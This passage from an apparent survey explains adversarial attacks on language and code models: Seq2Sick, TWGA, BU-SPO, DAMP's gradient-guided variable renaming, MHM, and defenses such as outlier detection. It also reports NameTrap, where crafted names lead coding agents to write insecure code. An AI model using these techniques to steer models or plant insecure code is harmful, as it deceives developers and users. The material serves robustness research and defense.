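Let $z_t^{(y)}$ be the model's score for word $y$ at position $t$ of the output. The model writes the word with the highest score. For a set of keywords $K$, the attack minimises

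$$\sum_{k \in K} \min_t \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\right\}$$

The difference on the right is how far the keyword trails the best other word at position $t$. Suppose the keyword "police" trails by 5.0, 1.2, 3.4 and 6.1 at the four positions of an output. The attack works on the second position, where the gap is smallest. Once the gap falls below zero, the model writes "police" there. The constant $\epsilon$ stops the attack from widening the keyword's lead beyond a safe margin.

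With two keywords, such as "police" and "arrest", the best position for both might be the same. Once the attack has put one keyword there, it therefore places the other elsewhere.

Finding the input words is the harder part. Cheng and colleagues first optimised the embeddings freely and then replaced each with the nearest real word, but all 100 attempts failed. Their final method converts the embeddings back to real words after every step. It also adds one penalty to keep most words unchanged and another to keep the altered embeddings close to those of real words.

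These are the results for randomly chosen keywords. The news texts for summarising averaged 30 words and the sentences for translation 11.5.

| Keywords | Summaries, success | Words changed | Translations, success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

Cheng and colleagues also tried to make the summary differ from the original at every position. They describe this as easier than placing a keyword, but it succeeded less often (86.0%) than placing a single keyword. An untargeted attack can therefore be harder than a targeted one if it has to change enough of the output.

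Seq2Sick worked under much looser rules than the attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, so its 100% for a single keyword doesn't necessarily contradict the tenfold drop they found for unlikely words. Seq2Sick doesn't have to replace a particular word or preserve the rest of the output, and it can put any word into the input.

### Edits that make the chosen word correct

Seq2Sick's word substitutions can change the meaning of the input, which is a problem. To get "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into a German translation, it changed "Two men wearing swim trunks jump" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes". The new input mentions a dog, so a translation that mentions one is partly right. To get "police arrest" into a summary, it changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter".

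Cheng and colleagues used an online sentiment classifier to check whether altered sentences kept their meaning, and it gave only 2.2% of 500 altered sentences a different sentiment. This is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved, because a sentence can turn into nonsense without becoming more positive or negative.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often this happens. They ran several attacks on an English-to-Chinese system and looked up the chosen words in a bilingual dictionary. When an attack added a Chinese word to the translation, they counted the example as invalid if the attack had also added one of the word's English equivalents to the source. When an attack removed a Chinese word, they checked whether it had also deleted the English equivalent from the source. The last column is the share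 of all texts on which the attack had a valid success, calculated from the previous two columns.

| Goal | Attack | Success | Invalid successes | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a word | Seq2Sick | 59.2% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Add a word | TextFooler, ranked by gradient | 0.85% | 25.0% | 0.6% |
| Add a word | Random replacement | 0% | – | 0% |
| Remove a word | TextFooler, ranked by gradient | 84.6% | 60.8% | 33.1% |
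| Remove a word | Random replacement | 53.9% | 64.1% | 19.4% |
| Remove a word | Targeted Flips (2020) | 45.6% | 67.7% | 14.7% |

Randomly replacing 30% of the input often removed a chosen word from the output, and did so more often than Targeted Flips, an attack designed for that purpose. It never added a chosen word, which supports the view that a specific goal is a better test of an attack.

Wu and colleagues responded with stricter rules. The attacker picks a word in the source, such as "working", and may change any other word. The attack succeeds if none of the dictionary's translations of "working" appears in the output. Under these rules, random replacement succeeded only 10.6% of the time against a transformer, while a version of Seq2Sick adapted to remove words succeeded 47.2% of the time.

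The paper's own attack, TWGA, reached 72.9%. It gives every possible token a probability at each position of the source, starting with nearly all the weight on the original text. Gradient descent then adjusts these probabilities to lower the scores of the correct translations, while two language models penalise unnatural text. The attack draws up to 100 altered sentences from the adjusted probabilities and stops at the first one that works.

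Human raters found 34% of a sample of TWGA's sentences meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. It can be unclear how "working" should be translated in a mediocre sentence, so there is some doubt about these successes too.

TWGA is an untargeted attack on part of a sentence, because any wrong translation of the chosen word counts as a success. Wu and colleagues call it targeted because it picks one word for the model to mistranslate. The stricter rules make the results more trustworthy, but they no longer test whether an attacker can choose the error.

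### The claim that synonyms and typos can't be aimed

In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), Yefet, Alon and Yahav present a targeted attack on models that read programs. They distinguish it from earlier attacks using synonyms and typos, which they say "allow only non-targeted attacks". Their examples include Belinkov and Bisk's random typos, HotFlip and the genetic attack.

Random typos are untargeted, but the genetic attack takes a target label as input, and in the SNLI test it had to make the model output that label. TextAttack later implemented the genetic attack as untargeted, so anyone who knows the attack only from that library won't know that the original takes a target label.

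HotFlip is a less clear case. Its published tests were untargeted, but Ebrahimi and colleagues had used the same gradients to put chosen words into translations a year before Yefet and colleagues' paper. Seq2Sick was also available by then.

*Deep Text Classification Can Be Fooled* (Liang and colleagues, 2017) seems to be an even earlier example. Its attack inserts and replaces words using typos and synonyms. Cheng and colleagues' overview of earlier attacks lists it as aimed at a specific class, but the overview has mistakes. For example, it describes DeepWordBug as an attack on two-label tasks, although Gao and colleagues also tested it on the four labels of AG News.

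Yefet and colleagues also suggest that targeted attacks depend on gradients. They say that edits such as swapping two statements in a program can't support targeted attacks because such edits aren't differentiable, and they dismiss an earlier attack on malware detectors for the same reason.

The target label's probability can also guide a search without gradients, as in the genetic attack and the targeted version of DeepWordBug. One method that Yefet and colleagues compared with their gradient attack also uses no gradients. It picks a new variable name by counting how often each name occurs with the target label in the training data, and it beat the gradient attack on four of the ten labels they tried.

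Gradients make the search more efficient, but Ebrahimi and colleagues' removal test probably overstates by how much, because it compared gradients with random edits. A black-box search that measured the effect of each edit would probably have done better than random.

### Four labels and ten

In *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran the same black-box attack with and without a target. Their method, BU-SPO, can replace pairs of words as well as single words, so it can change "high school" to "secondary school" rather than "tall school". It finds the best substitute for each word or pair, keeps the most effective one, and then tries adding each of the others to it.

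Making the attack targeted took three changes:

- An altered text counts as a success only if the model gives it the target label.
- The search ranks edits by how much they raise the target label's probability, instead of how much they lower the correct label's.
- When the attack replaces a name, it uses the most common name of the same type from texts with the target label.

These are the success rates on AG News for the version of BU-SPO that picks the successful text closest in meaning to the original:

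| Model | Untargeted | Target: World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, reads words | 93.4% | 95.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| Recurrent, reads words | 89.1% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.0% | 88.8% |
| Convolutional, reads characters | 91.5% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

For the two models that read words, requiring a particular wrong label barely lowered the attacker's success rate. The high rates come from aiming at that label, because an untargeted attack would produce it only by chance. Averaged over the three wrong labels, that would be a third of its successes, or about 30% of articles.

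Some of the targeted rates are higher than the untargeted ones. This would be impossible if the search always found a successful edit when one existed. The third change may explain the difference, because it gives the targeted search better substitutes to try, namely names typical of the target label. Including test articles that already had the target label would raise the targeted rates further.

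Replacing an organisation's name in a World article with one that often appears in sports news makes "Sports" a more reasonable answer. Yang and colleagues used only an automatic similarity score to check the meaning, so it isn't clear how many of the altered articles still belonged in their original category.

An untargeted success rate doesn't show how much success depends on the target label. BU-SPO made the character-level model misclassify 91.5% of articles, but an attacker who wanted the label "World" would have succeeded on only 66.0% and would have had to change an average of 9.1 words instead of 3.6. The attack could make the model label nearly every article "Sci/Tech".

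Yang and colleagues report only untargeted results for Yahoo! Answers, which has ten labels. The attack succeeded on 87.2% of questions against the convolutional model that reads words and 98.3% against the one that reads characters. It changed an average of 2.0 and 1.0 words respectively, fewer than on AG News. Any of nine wrong labels counts as a success here, compared with three on AG News, and the models were also less accurate on clean text, at 71.2% and 64.6%.

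These successes would produce a chosen label by chance on about one question in ten. An attack that aimed for that label could succeed at any rate from near zero to the untargeted rate, or slightly above it if the search again had better names to try.

In *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres*, Lepekhin and Sharoff (2021) ran a version of TextFooler that aims for a chosen label. They attacked a classifier that sorts texts into ten genres, such as news, fiction and legal documents. The targeted attack succeeded on 37.2% of English texts and 59.3% of Russian ones, compared with 35.8% and 51.4% for the untargeted attack.

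However, Lepekhin and Sharoff use "targeted" in an unusual sense. They took texts that the classifier had got wrong and edited them until it gave the correct label. Those texts were probably close to the correct label already, so the results are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could cause a chosen error. They describe their targeted attacks as considerably harder, but the attacks were harder only in that fewer succeeded, and fewer succeeded because there were fewer misclassified texts to start from. The experiment does show that changing only TextFooler's rule for choosing replacements is enough to aim it at one label out of ten.

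### Why researchers rarely chose a target

Two of the reasons researchers used untargeted attacks have nothing to do with the difficulty of targeted ones. The most common tests used film reviews with two labels, which leave only one wrong answer and so no target to choose. The other reason is habit, since an untargeted attack can use the loss on the correct label, which the model's training already provides. To target a chosen label instead, an attacker can flip the sign of the loss and swap the label, or make the three changes that Yang and colleagues made.

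An untargeted test is also simpler to run and report. With ten labels, a targeted test must either cover all nine wrong answers for each text or use a rule to choose among them, and its success rate will usually be lower.

The shortage of safe synonyms is an obstacle. In Wu and colleagues' test, Seq2Sick often added a chosen word, while TextFooler almost never did. Both used gradients, but Seq2Sick could use any word in the vocabulary, while TextFooler was limited to synonyms. TextFooler did well only at the much easier goal of removing a word. A small set of synonyms may include several that cause some error but none that causes the error the attacker wants.

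Short texts give the attacker even fewer altered versions to try. Suppose every word has four safe synonyms and the attacker may change a quarter of the words. A nine-word sentence then has 612 altered versions, since only two words can change. A 30-word text, with up to seven changes, has about 36 billion. The 612 versions may well include one that causes a wrong answer, but they are less likely to include one that causes the particular wrong answer the attacker wants.

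These obstacles depend on the task. Yang and colleagues worked with four news labels and articles of about 38 words, and had enough substitutes to make two of their three models give nearly any label they chose. In translation, where a model chooses from tens of thousands of output words, synonyms were rarely enough. Researchers therefore had a good technical reason to use untargeted attacks in translation, but much less of one in classification.

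### Steering towards a distant label

A target can also help an attacker who doesn't care which error results. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, use one to make untargeted attacks transfer better from a substitute model to the real one. Their attack, TDOA, sees only the labels that the victim returns:

1. Query the victim on 50 texts and record its labels.
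2. Sort the texts into three groups by the similarity of their embeddings and labels, so that "joy" and "love" might end up together.
3. Train a substitute model to predict the group.
4. For each text to attack, find the group furthest from it in meaning. Replace words with synonyms that raise the substitute's probability for that group.
5. Stop when the substitute's answer changes or the text has drifted too far from the original, and send the result to the victim.

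An ordinary attack on a substitute model stops just past the nearest boundary between labels. The victim model's boundary may lie slightly further on, so the altered text can fail to change that model's answer. Aiming for the most distant group is meant to move the text further from its original label.

However, the attack uses that group only to set its direction and doesn't have to reach it. It stops as soon as the substitute model's answer changes, and it succeeds if the victim model's label changes at all.

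TDOA was tested on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced. With one query per text, it changed GPT-4o's label for 40.8% of a set of emotional tweets and GPT-4.1's label for 50.3%. With five altered versions per text, any of which could succeed, the rates rose to 63.7% and 75.2%. Without the distant target, the one-query average across both models fell from 45.5% to 37.1%.

Part of the gain seems to come from changing the text's meaning more. The distant target lowered the average similarity to the original from 0.978 to 0.969. Using four groups instead of three raised the success rate from 43.5% to 50.4% but lowered the similarity from 0.970 to 0.947.

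The success condition is also very loose. Wang and colleagues compare the victim's new label with its old one without checking whether the new one is wrong. A change from "joy" to "love" counts, and so would a change from "joy" to "happy", since chat models sometimes answer with a word that isn't on the list of labels. Requiring a particular label from the opposite end of the list would have ruled out most of these cases.

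## DAMP: attacking models of code by renaming a variable

This short Java function adds up a list of prices:

```
int sumPrices(int[] prices) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int p : prices) total += p;
    return total;
}
```

A typo attack might change "return" to "retuXn", and the function would no longer compile. A synonym attack might change "sumPrices" to "addPrices", which breaks every call to the function elsewhere in the program. Or it might replace "total" with "sum" in the second line only, so that the next two lines use a variable that doesn't exist. Other edits, such as changing "+=" to "-=", give a function that compiles but computes something else.

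In *CodeAttack*, Jha and Reddy (2022) ran TextFooler on C# programs. It changed the opening keywords of one method from "public override void" to "audiences revoked canceling".

### Which edits a program allows

Yefet and colleagues list five properties of code that attacks on text ignore:

- **Repeated variables.** A variable usually occurs in several places. The attack has to rename all of them together, and the search has to estimate their combined effect.
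- **Syntax.** Keywords and operators have fixed meanings, so the attacker can safely change little except the names that programmers make up.
- **Links between parts.** A function and its calls must share a name, and a new name can't clash with one already in use. The search can also exploit these links, because a new name in one method can change a model's answer about another.
- **Readability.** A strange name may make a programmer suspicious.
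- **Compilation.** The altered program still has to compile.

Most of these are limits on the allowed edits, which Morris and colleagues' four-part description of an attack calls the transformation and the constraints. Only repeated variables require a change to how the search scores an edit, and that change is a simple sum. Most of the search method therefore also works on programs, though Yefet and colleagues are right that a sentence attack has to be adapted first.

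The edits that remain are semantics-preserving transformations, which change a program's text but not what it does. Yefet and colleagues use two of them, renaming a variable and adding a variable that the program never uses. Others, such as swapping two independent statements, require analysing the program to make sure that its behaviour stays the same. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and Wang (2020) allow an attacker to apply several transformations in sequence. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (2021) optimises several together and reports a 52% improvement over an earlier attack.

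Programs are in some ways easier to attack than sentences. Renaming the variable "total" throughout a function doesn't change what the function computes, so people don't need to check that the correct answer is still the same. There are exceptions. In C#, for example, a caller can refer to a function's parameters by name, so renaming a parameter is safe only if no caller does that. The attacker also has far more substitutes than in targeted attacks on text, where safe synonyms were scarce, because a variable can have almost any name.

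### The models under attack

Yefet and colleagues attacked three models, including code2vec, which predicts the name of a Java method from its body. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (*code2vec*, 2018) trained it on 14 million methods. It uses the paths between pairs of leaves in the program's syntax tree, which shows how the pieces of code nest inside one another. In "x = 7;", for example, a path runs from "x" up to the assignment and down to "7".

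The model looks up embeddings for the path and the item at each end, and combines the three into one vector. It then averages the vectors for all the paths, using learned attention weights, and compares the result with an embedding for each of about 200,000 possible method names. A method whose paths resemble those of many sorting methods should get a vector close to the embedding for "sort".

Each variable name has its own embedding, so the model treats "newArray" and "oldArray" as no more related than any other two names. The model depends heavily on these names. When Alon and colleagues hid all the names and keywords and left only the paths, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 58.4 to 12.3. Hiding the paths and keeping the names lowered the score only to 40.6. They trained the model on popular open-source projects, where variable names are usually good, and warned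 that uninformative or adversarial names would make its predictions less accurate.

The other two models perform a task called variable misuse. Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017), in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, hide one use of a variable in a program, and the model has to pick the right variable from those the compiler would accept there. This can reveal bugs that a compiler misses. In the open-source project RavenDB, a programmer had checked the variable "clazz" twice and never checked "first", and the model correctly suggested "first" for the second check.

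Their model, a gated graph neural network (GGNN), turns the program into a graph. Edges connect neighbouring pieces of code, and link each use of a variable to the places where the program last read or changed it. Each node repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. The best version picked the right variable 85.5% of the time. *GNN-FiLM* (2019) introduced a variant in which the information passed along an edge depends on the nodes at both ends.

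### How DAMP picks a name

The attack is called DAMP, for Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs. It is a white-box attack, and its targeted version works as follows:

1. Choose a variable and represent its name as a one-hot vector over all the names in the model's vocabulary.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector, using the target label as if it were correct.
3. Take the name that should lower this loss the most.
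4. Rename the variable everywhere and run the model. If the model gives the target label, stop.
5. Otherwise, start again from the new name.

Let $\bar{v}$ be the one-hot vector of the current name, $x$ the program, $y$ the correct label and $t$ the target. The targeted step is

$$v' = \bar{v} - \eta \, \nabla_{\bar{v}} J(x, t)$$

and the untargeted step is

$$v' = \bar{v} + \eta \, \nabla_{\bar{v}} J(x, y)$$

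where $\eta$ is the size of the step. As with images, the two versions differ only in the label and the sign. The result $v'$ is no longer a one-hot vector but a list of scores, one for each name, and DAMP picks the highest.

For a single variable, this ranks names just as HotFlip ranks characters. HotFlip also subtracts the gradient's entry for the current character, because it compares edits at positions where the current characters differ. DAMP compares new names for one variable, so subtracting the entry for the current name would change every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

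Taken literally, the formula would often return the old name. The old name starts with a score of 1 and the others with 0, so another name is chosen only if $\eta$ times its estimated gain exceeds 1. Ranking the names by the gradient alone avoids this, and Yefet and colleagues describe the step that way elsewhere in their paper.

The difference from HotFlip comes from repeated variables. If a variable occurs at positions $1$ to $m$, and $x_p$ is the one-hot vector at position $p$, then all of these vectors have to change together. By the chain rule, the gradient for the variable is the sum of the gradients at its occurrences:

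$$\nabla_{\bar{v}} J = \sum_{p=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_p} J$$

In an invented example, the variable "data" occurs three times, and the attacker wants to lower the loss for a target label:

| Name | Occurrence 1 | Occurrence 2 | Occurrence 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| data (now) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| items | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| total | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| key | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

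An attack that treated each position separately would write "items" in the first position, "key" in the second and "total" in the third, and the program wouldn't compile. DAMP uses the last column and picks "key", with an estimated change in the loss of −0.3 − 0.6 = −0.9. The name "items" is the worst of the three overall, although it is the best for the first position. HotFlip already adds up the estimated changes from several flips when it inserts a letter and shifts the rest of the word.

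Yefet and colleagues contrast their method, DAMP, with attacks that shift an embedding slightly and then look for the nearest real name. DAMP scores each name by the dot product of its embedding with the gradient at the embedding layer, which finds names that lie in the right direction at any distance. But the score is only an estimate of a name's effect. It may be poor for a distant name, and poorer still when the variable's name changes in many places at once, so DAMP has to check each name by running the model.

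On code2vec, DAMP tries the two best names and then the two best follow-ups to each, so it checks at most six names from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. The search takes a few seconds at most.

In the best-known example, code2vec is given a method that sorts an array of numbers and predicts the name "sort" with 98.54% confidence. DAMP changes the prediction by renaming the variable "array", which occurs nine times, without changing what the method does. Renaming it to "ttypes" makes code2vec predict "contains", the attacker's target, with 99.97% confidence. Renaming it to "mstyleids" gives "get", and renaming it to "possiblematches" gives "indexOf".

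### Results on method names

Yefet and colleagues attacked only methods that code2vec had named correctly. They report robustness, the share of attacks that failed, so the tables here show 100% minus their figures. These are the untargeted success rates, with the same number of tries for each method:

| | Renaming a variable | Adding an unused variable |
|---|---|---|
| Random names | 65.9% | 45.1% |
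| Names chosen by counting | 46.5% | 16.0% |
| DAMP | 94.0% | 78.2% |

The 94.0% success rate is less impressive next to the 65.9% for random names. A model is a poor test of an attack if a few random names can usually mislead it. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou made much the same argument about machine translation.

The targeted results are more informative. With some 200,000 possible answers, an untargeted attack would almost never produce a particular one by luck. Yefet and colleagues picked ten target labels at random from those that occurred at least 10,000 times in the training data:

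| Target label | Using the label itself as the name | Names chosen by counting | DAMP | DAMP, unused variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mergeFrom | 27.2% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 77.4% |
| init | 15.5% | 25.7% | 51.6% | 12.4% |
| run | 4.9% | 59.1% | 48.5% | 22.4% |
| load | 13.3% | 14.5% | 44.4% | 13.4% |
| remove | 15.1% | 15.2% | 36.9% | 20.0% |
| add | 7.1% | 13.3% | 31.4% | 6.3% |
| value | 0.2% | 28.2% | 23.3% | 1.7% |
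| size | 0.5% | 22.1% | 21.7% | 4.0% |
| isEmpty | 11.4% | 1.9% | 21.0% | 12.4% |
| clear | 10.4% | 11.0% | 17.2% | 2.1% |
| Average | 10.6% | 28.2% | 38.5% | 17.2% |

The paper's abstract gives a targeted success rate of "up to 89%", which is the rate for the label "mergeFrom" alone. The average across all ten labels is 38.5%, or 32.9% without "mergeFrom". All ten labels were common, so the average for rarer labels could well be lower.

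The counting method did slightly better than DAMP on "mergeFrom", the label behind the headline, and it also won on "run", "value" and "size". For a target label $t$ and a variable name $v$, it computes

$$\frac{\#(t, v)}{\#(v)}$$

which is the number of times the name occurs in training methods labelled $t$, divided by the number of times it occurs at all. A name that occurs almost only in methods called "run" is therefore a good choice for an attacker who wants "run". "MergeFrom" may be an extreme case, because a widely used Google tool writes methods with that name automatically, and the variable names in them are probably rare elsewhere.

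An attacker with the training data could run both methods. Taking the better result for each label gives an average of 40.3%, and the true combined rate would be at least that high. *STRATA* (2020) also found that choosing names without gradients can work better. Its attack on a related model, code2seq, beat all but one of the gradient-based attacks from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, and that one could make larger changes to the program.

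Still, DAMP did better than counting on six of the ten labels, by a factor of about three on "load" and eleven on "isEmpty". Counting uses only the label and the name, while the gradient also depends on the rest of the method's code.

### Results on variable misuse

The two graph models build a name's embedding from its characters, so DAMP computes gradients for each character and can use any string as the new name. In one C# program, the GGNN correctly chose the field "DestinationType" for a gap in a method called "Equals". After DAMP renamed the variable "destination" to "scsqbhj" in a different method, the model chose "SourceType" instead. Both fields have the same type, so the program compiles either way.

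Renaming the variable doesn't change the program's behaviour. Yefet and colleagues say that the attack introduces a real bug, but the bug appears only if somebody accepts the model's suggestion. The attack could also hide an existing bug, if it makes the model predict the wrong variable that the code already uses.

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| GGNN, random characters | 3.8% | 2.2% |
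| GGNN, DAMP | 42.0% | 31.0% |
| GNN-FiLM, random characters | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| GNN-FiLM, DAMP | 16.5% | 12.4% |

The targeted and untargeted rates are close here. Each gap has two to five candidates, so it has only one to four wrong answers.

Yefet and colleagues suggest that code2vec was easier to attack because it has fewer layers, many more parameters and a much longer list of possible answers. The rules were also looser on code2vec, where DAMP could rename any variable in the method. On the graph models, it could rename only a variable that was neither the correct answer nor the target. The experiments don't separate the effects of these differences.

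GNN-FiLM held up better than the GGNN, even though DAMP took up to ten steps against GNN-FiLM and up to three against the GGNN. Yefet and colleagues suggest this may be because GNN-FiLM relies more on the program's structure and less on names, but they didn't test this explanation.

They also didn't test whether programmers notice the new names. They argue that some variables hardly affect how readable a program is, but "scsqbhj" would look odd in most code reviews. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) had the same problem with an attack on code search engines, a use that Yefet and colleagues had foreseen. Names chosen by the gradient alone were long and unintelligible, so the attack requires a new name to have at least as many underscores or capital letters as the old one, and also favours names that resemble words in the search query. The rule about underscores and capitals made the attack only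 slightly less effective.

### Adding an unused variable

The other version of DAMP leaves the existing code unchanged and adds one declaration at the end of the method, such as "int upperhexdigits;". It then searches for a better name for the new variable in the usual way. Adding that declaration made code2vec label the sorting method "escape" with 100% confidence.

In targeted attacks, adding a new variable succeeded 17.2% of the time on average, compared with 38.5% for renaming an existing one. A new variable occurs only once, so it affects fewer of the paths in the model's input.

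Adding the same line can fool a model on several programs, though Yefet and colleagues found that this was rare. For example, adding "int introsorter = 0;" made code2vec give the label "sort" to both a method that reverses an array and one that finds an item's position. They also found no significant evidence that an example made to fool one model fools another trained on the same data. This weakens their argument that attackers don't need the real model's weights because they could train an imitation, although an imitation trained on the real model's answers might match it more closely.

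The attack in the paper adds a declaration of an unused variable. Code editors flag these, and a simple filter could delete them before the model reads the program. No filter can catch all code that has no effect, because that problem is undecidable in general, but catching an unused variable doesn't require solving it.

### Defenses and what they cost

Yefet and colleagues tested several defenses on code2vec. The F1 scores are measured on methods that the original model named correctly, so that model scores 100 by definition. The other columns show DAMP's success rate.

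| Defense | F1 without attack | Untargeted, renaming | Untargeted, unused variable | Target "run", renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94.0% | 77.2% | 48.5% |
| Hide variable names from the trained model | 80.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hide them during training too | 90.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outlier detection | 97.9 | 25.7% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 31.2% | 0.7% | 5.5% |
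| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 86.4% | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| Keep only 100,000 names | 99.0 | 97.4% | 80.4% | 67.5% |
| Keep only 10,000 names | 92.7 | 93.4% | 68.9% | 54.2% |

(The 77.2% for an undefended model is a point lower than in the earlier table because the paper gives two slightly different figures.)

Ignoring variable names protects a model completely against both versions of the attack, because the part that the attacker changes is hidden from the model. If the model is trained without variable names from the start, its F1 falls by about ten points. Alon and colleagues found a much larger drop when they hid names, but they also hid keywords and every other name in the code, including those of the functions that a method calls. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) takes the idea further, with a transformer whose design makes its output independent of the choice of names, so it can't use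 the information in a good name.

Outlier detection defends a model without retraining it. It finds the variable whose embedding is furthest from the average embedding of the other names and constants in the method. If the distance is above a threshold, it replaces that name with "unknown". This lowers F1 by about two points. A lower threshold would give more protection but reduce F1 further.

Outlier detection probably protects less well than its results suggest, because Yefet and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about it. An attacker who did could restrict the search to names close to the others in the method. Even against an attacker who doesn't, the protection varies by target. Outlier detection cut the success rate of renaming attacks from 89.6% to 0.02% for the target "mergeFrom", but only from 44.4% to 39.7% for "load". The average over the ten targets fell from 38.5%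 to 9.7%.

Adversarial training did slightly better on that average (7.2%). For every method in the training set, the model also learns from a version altered by one step of the untargeted attack, which makes training about three times slower. Fine-tuning a finished model on altered methods alone was much worse. The model lost 15 points of F1 and remained easy to attack. With "run" as the target, the unused-variable attack's success rate rose from 22.4% to 43.4%.

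*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (2022) trains models by adding noise to the embeddings of names instead of replacing the names. It adds the same noise to every occurrence of a name, because different noise at each occurrence would make one variable look like several.

Limiting the vocabulary was meant to remove rare names, whose embeddings the model has had little chance to learn. It didn't help against renaming, and a model limited to 100,000 names was easier to attack than the original. So rare names can't fully explain why the attack works.

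In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a newer defense that also works without retraining. It makes 100 copies of a program, randomly changes letters in 90% of the names in each copy, and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. They tested it on CodeBERT, a version of BERT for code, against three attacks that came after DAMP. On the task of detecting whether a program contains a defect, the defense cut the attacks' average success rate from 42.4% to 9.7%. The model's accuracy stayed at about 62%, which is not high for a yes/no question. Each answer took 0.72 seconds, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for defenses that retrain the model.

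Han and colleagues also claim to guarantee that, on average, an attacker can change 1.63 of a program's 6.55 names without affecting the answer. Their proof treats a name altered by the defense as completely hidden. But a name with a few changed letters still contains most of what the attacker wrote, so the proof doesn't cover the defense they ran. The voting method that certified GPT-3.5 against synonyms had a similar gap.

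### Names in newer models

The models that DAMP attacked are small and old, and recent ones vary widely in how much renaming affects them. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) had models predict the output of short Python functions before and after replacing every name with a random one common in real projects. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.4%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2% to about 76.4%.

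GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy may have little to do with names. Its accuracy fell by about the same amount when Spiess and colleagues kept the names and rearranged the code, and it fell to 79.6% when they kept the code and changed only the inputs. A model that had memorised the answers to a public benchmark would show the same pattern. The accuracy of GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model, barely changed with new inputs.

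Those names were random, but *NameTrap* (2026) tests names chosen to suggest a particular kind of security weakness. It gives these names to variables in a file and measures how often coding agents, which edit and write programs on a user's behalf, then produce insecure code. Averaged over six agents, they did so 31.1% of the time with the chosen names, 11.8% with random names and 6.6% with neutral ones. When the weakness was a poor choice of encryption method, random names led Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to produce insecure code 60% of the time. Part of the effect therefore comes from losing the original names, as it did when random names misled code2vec.

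## Later attacks on models of code

DAMP needs the model's gradients and a single one-hot entry for each variable name. Many newer models of code split names into subwords, and an attacker often can't read their weights. Three later attacks therefore use black-box searches, much like the searches used against sentence models but with different rules about what the attacker may edit.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, showed why attacks on code need different rules from attacks on ordinary text. They tested Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, using embeddings and a language model trained on code, against a classifier that reads a C or C++ program and decides which of 104 programming exercises it solves. The attack fooled the classifier on 92.5% of the programs, but only 11.1% of the altered programs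 that fooled it were still valid code, so the real success rate was 10.3%.

### MHM: sampling new names

Their own attack, the Metropolis–Hastings Modifier (MHM), only renames variables and functions:

1. List the variables and functions that the program declares, and pick one at random.
2. Pick a new name at random from a vocabulary, leaving out names the program already declares.
3. Replace the old name everywhere and query the model.
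4. Accept or reject the new version, using the rule below.
5. Repeat until the model gives a wrong label or the attack reaches its limit.

Let $F_y(x)$ be the probability the model gives to the correct label for the current version $x$, and let $x'$ be the version with the new name. MHM accepts $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1, \frac{1 - F_y(x')}{1 - F_y(x)}\right\}$$

In an invented example, the wrong labels start with a total probability of 0.10, and renaming "a" to "argc" raises it to 0.15. The ratio of new to old is 1.5, so MHM always accepts the change. The next proposal would lower the total to 0.06, a ratio of 0.4, so MHM accepts it 40% of the time. A greedy search would never accept a step backwards, so it can get stuck.

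The rule comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method physicists devised in the 1950s to draw random samples with probability proportional to a score. Here the samples are programs with renamed identifiers, and the score is the probability of an error.

On 1,000 correctly classified programs per model, MHM succeeded on 71.3% against a network that processes code as a sequence and 92.1% against one that processes its syntax tree. The syntax-tree network was more accurate on unaltered code (98.2%, compared with 92.9%). All the altered programs compiled and gave the same outputs as the originals on the test cases.

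MHM is untargeted because the ratio adds up the probabilities of all 103 wrong labels. Using the probability of one chosen label instead would make the attack targeted, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try that.

In one successful attack, MHM changed "sushu" to "maxindex". "Sushu" is the romanized Chinese word for "prime number", so the classifier had used the name to identify which exercise the program solved. Adding 2,000 adversarial examples to the training data made such names less reliable clues and barely reduced accuracy on clean code. A new attack succeeded 46.4% of the time on one retrained model and 54.7% on the other.

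### ALERT: names that suit the code

MHM's random names can look absurd. In one C function, it renamed "buffer" to "qmp_async_cmd_handler". *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presented ALERT, an attack meant to pick names that a programmer might have chosen. It renamed the same variable to "queue".

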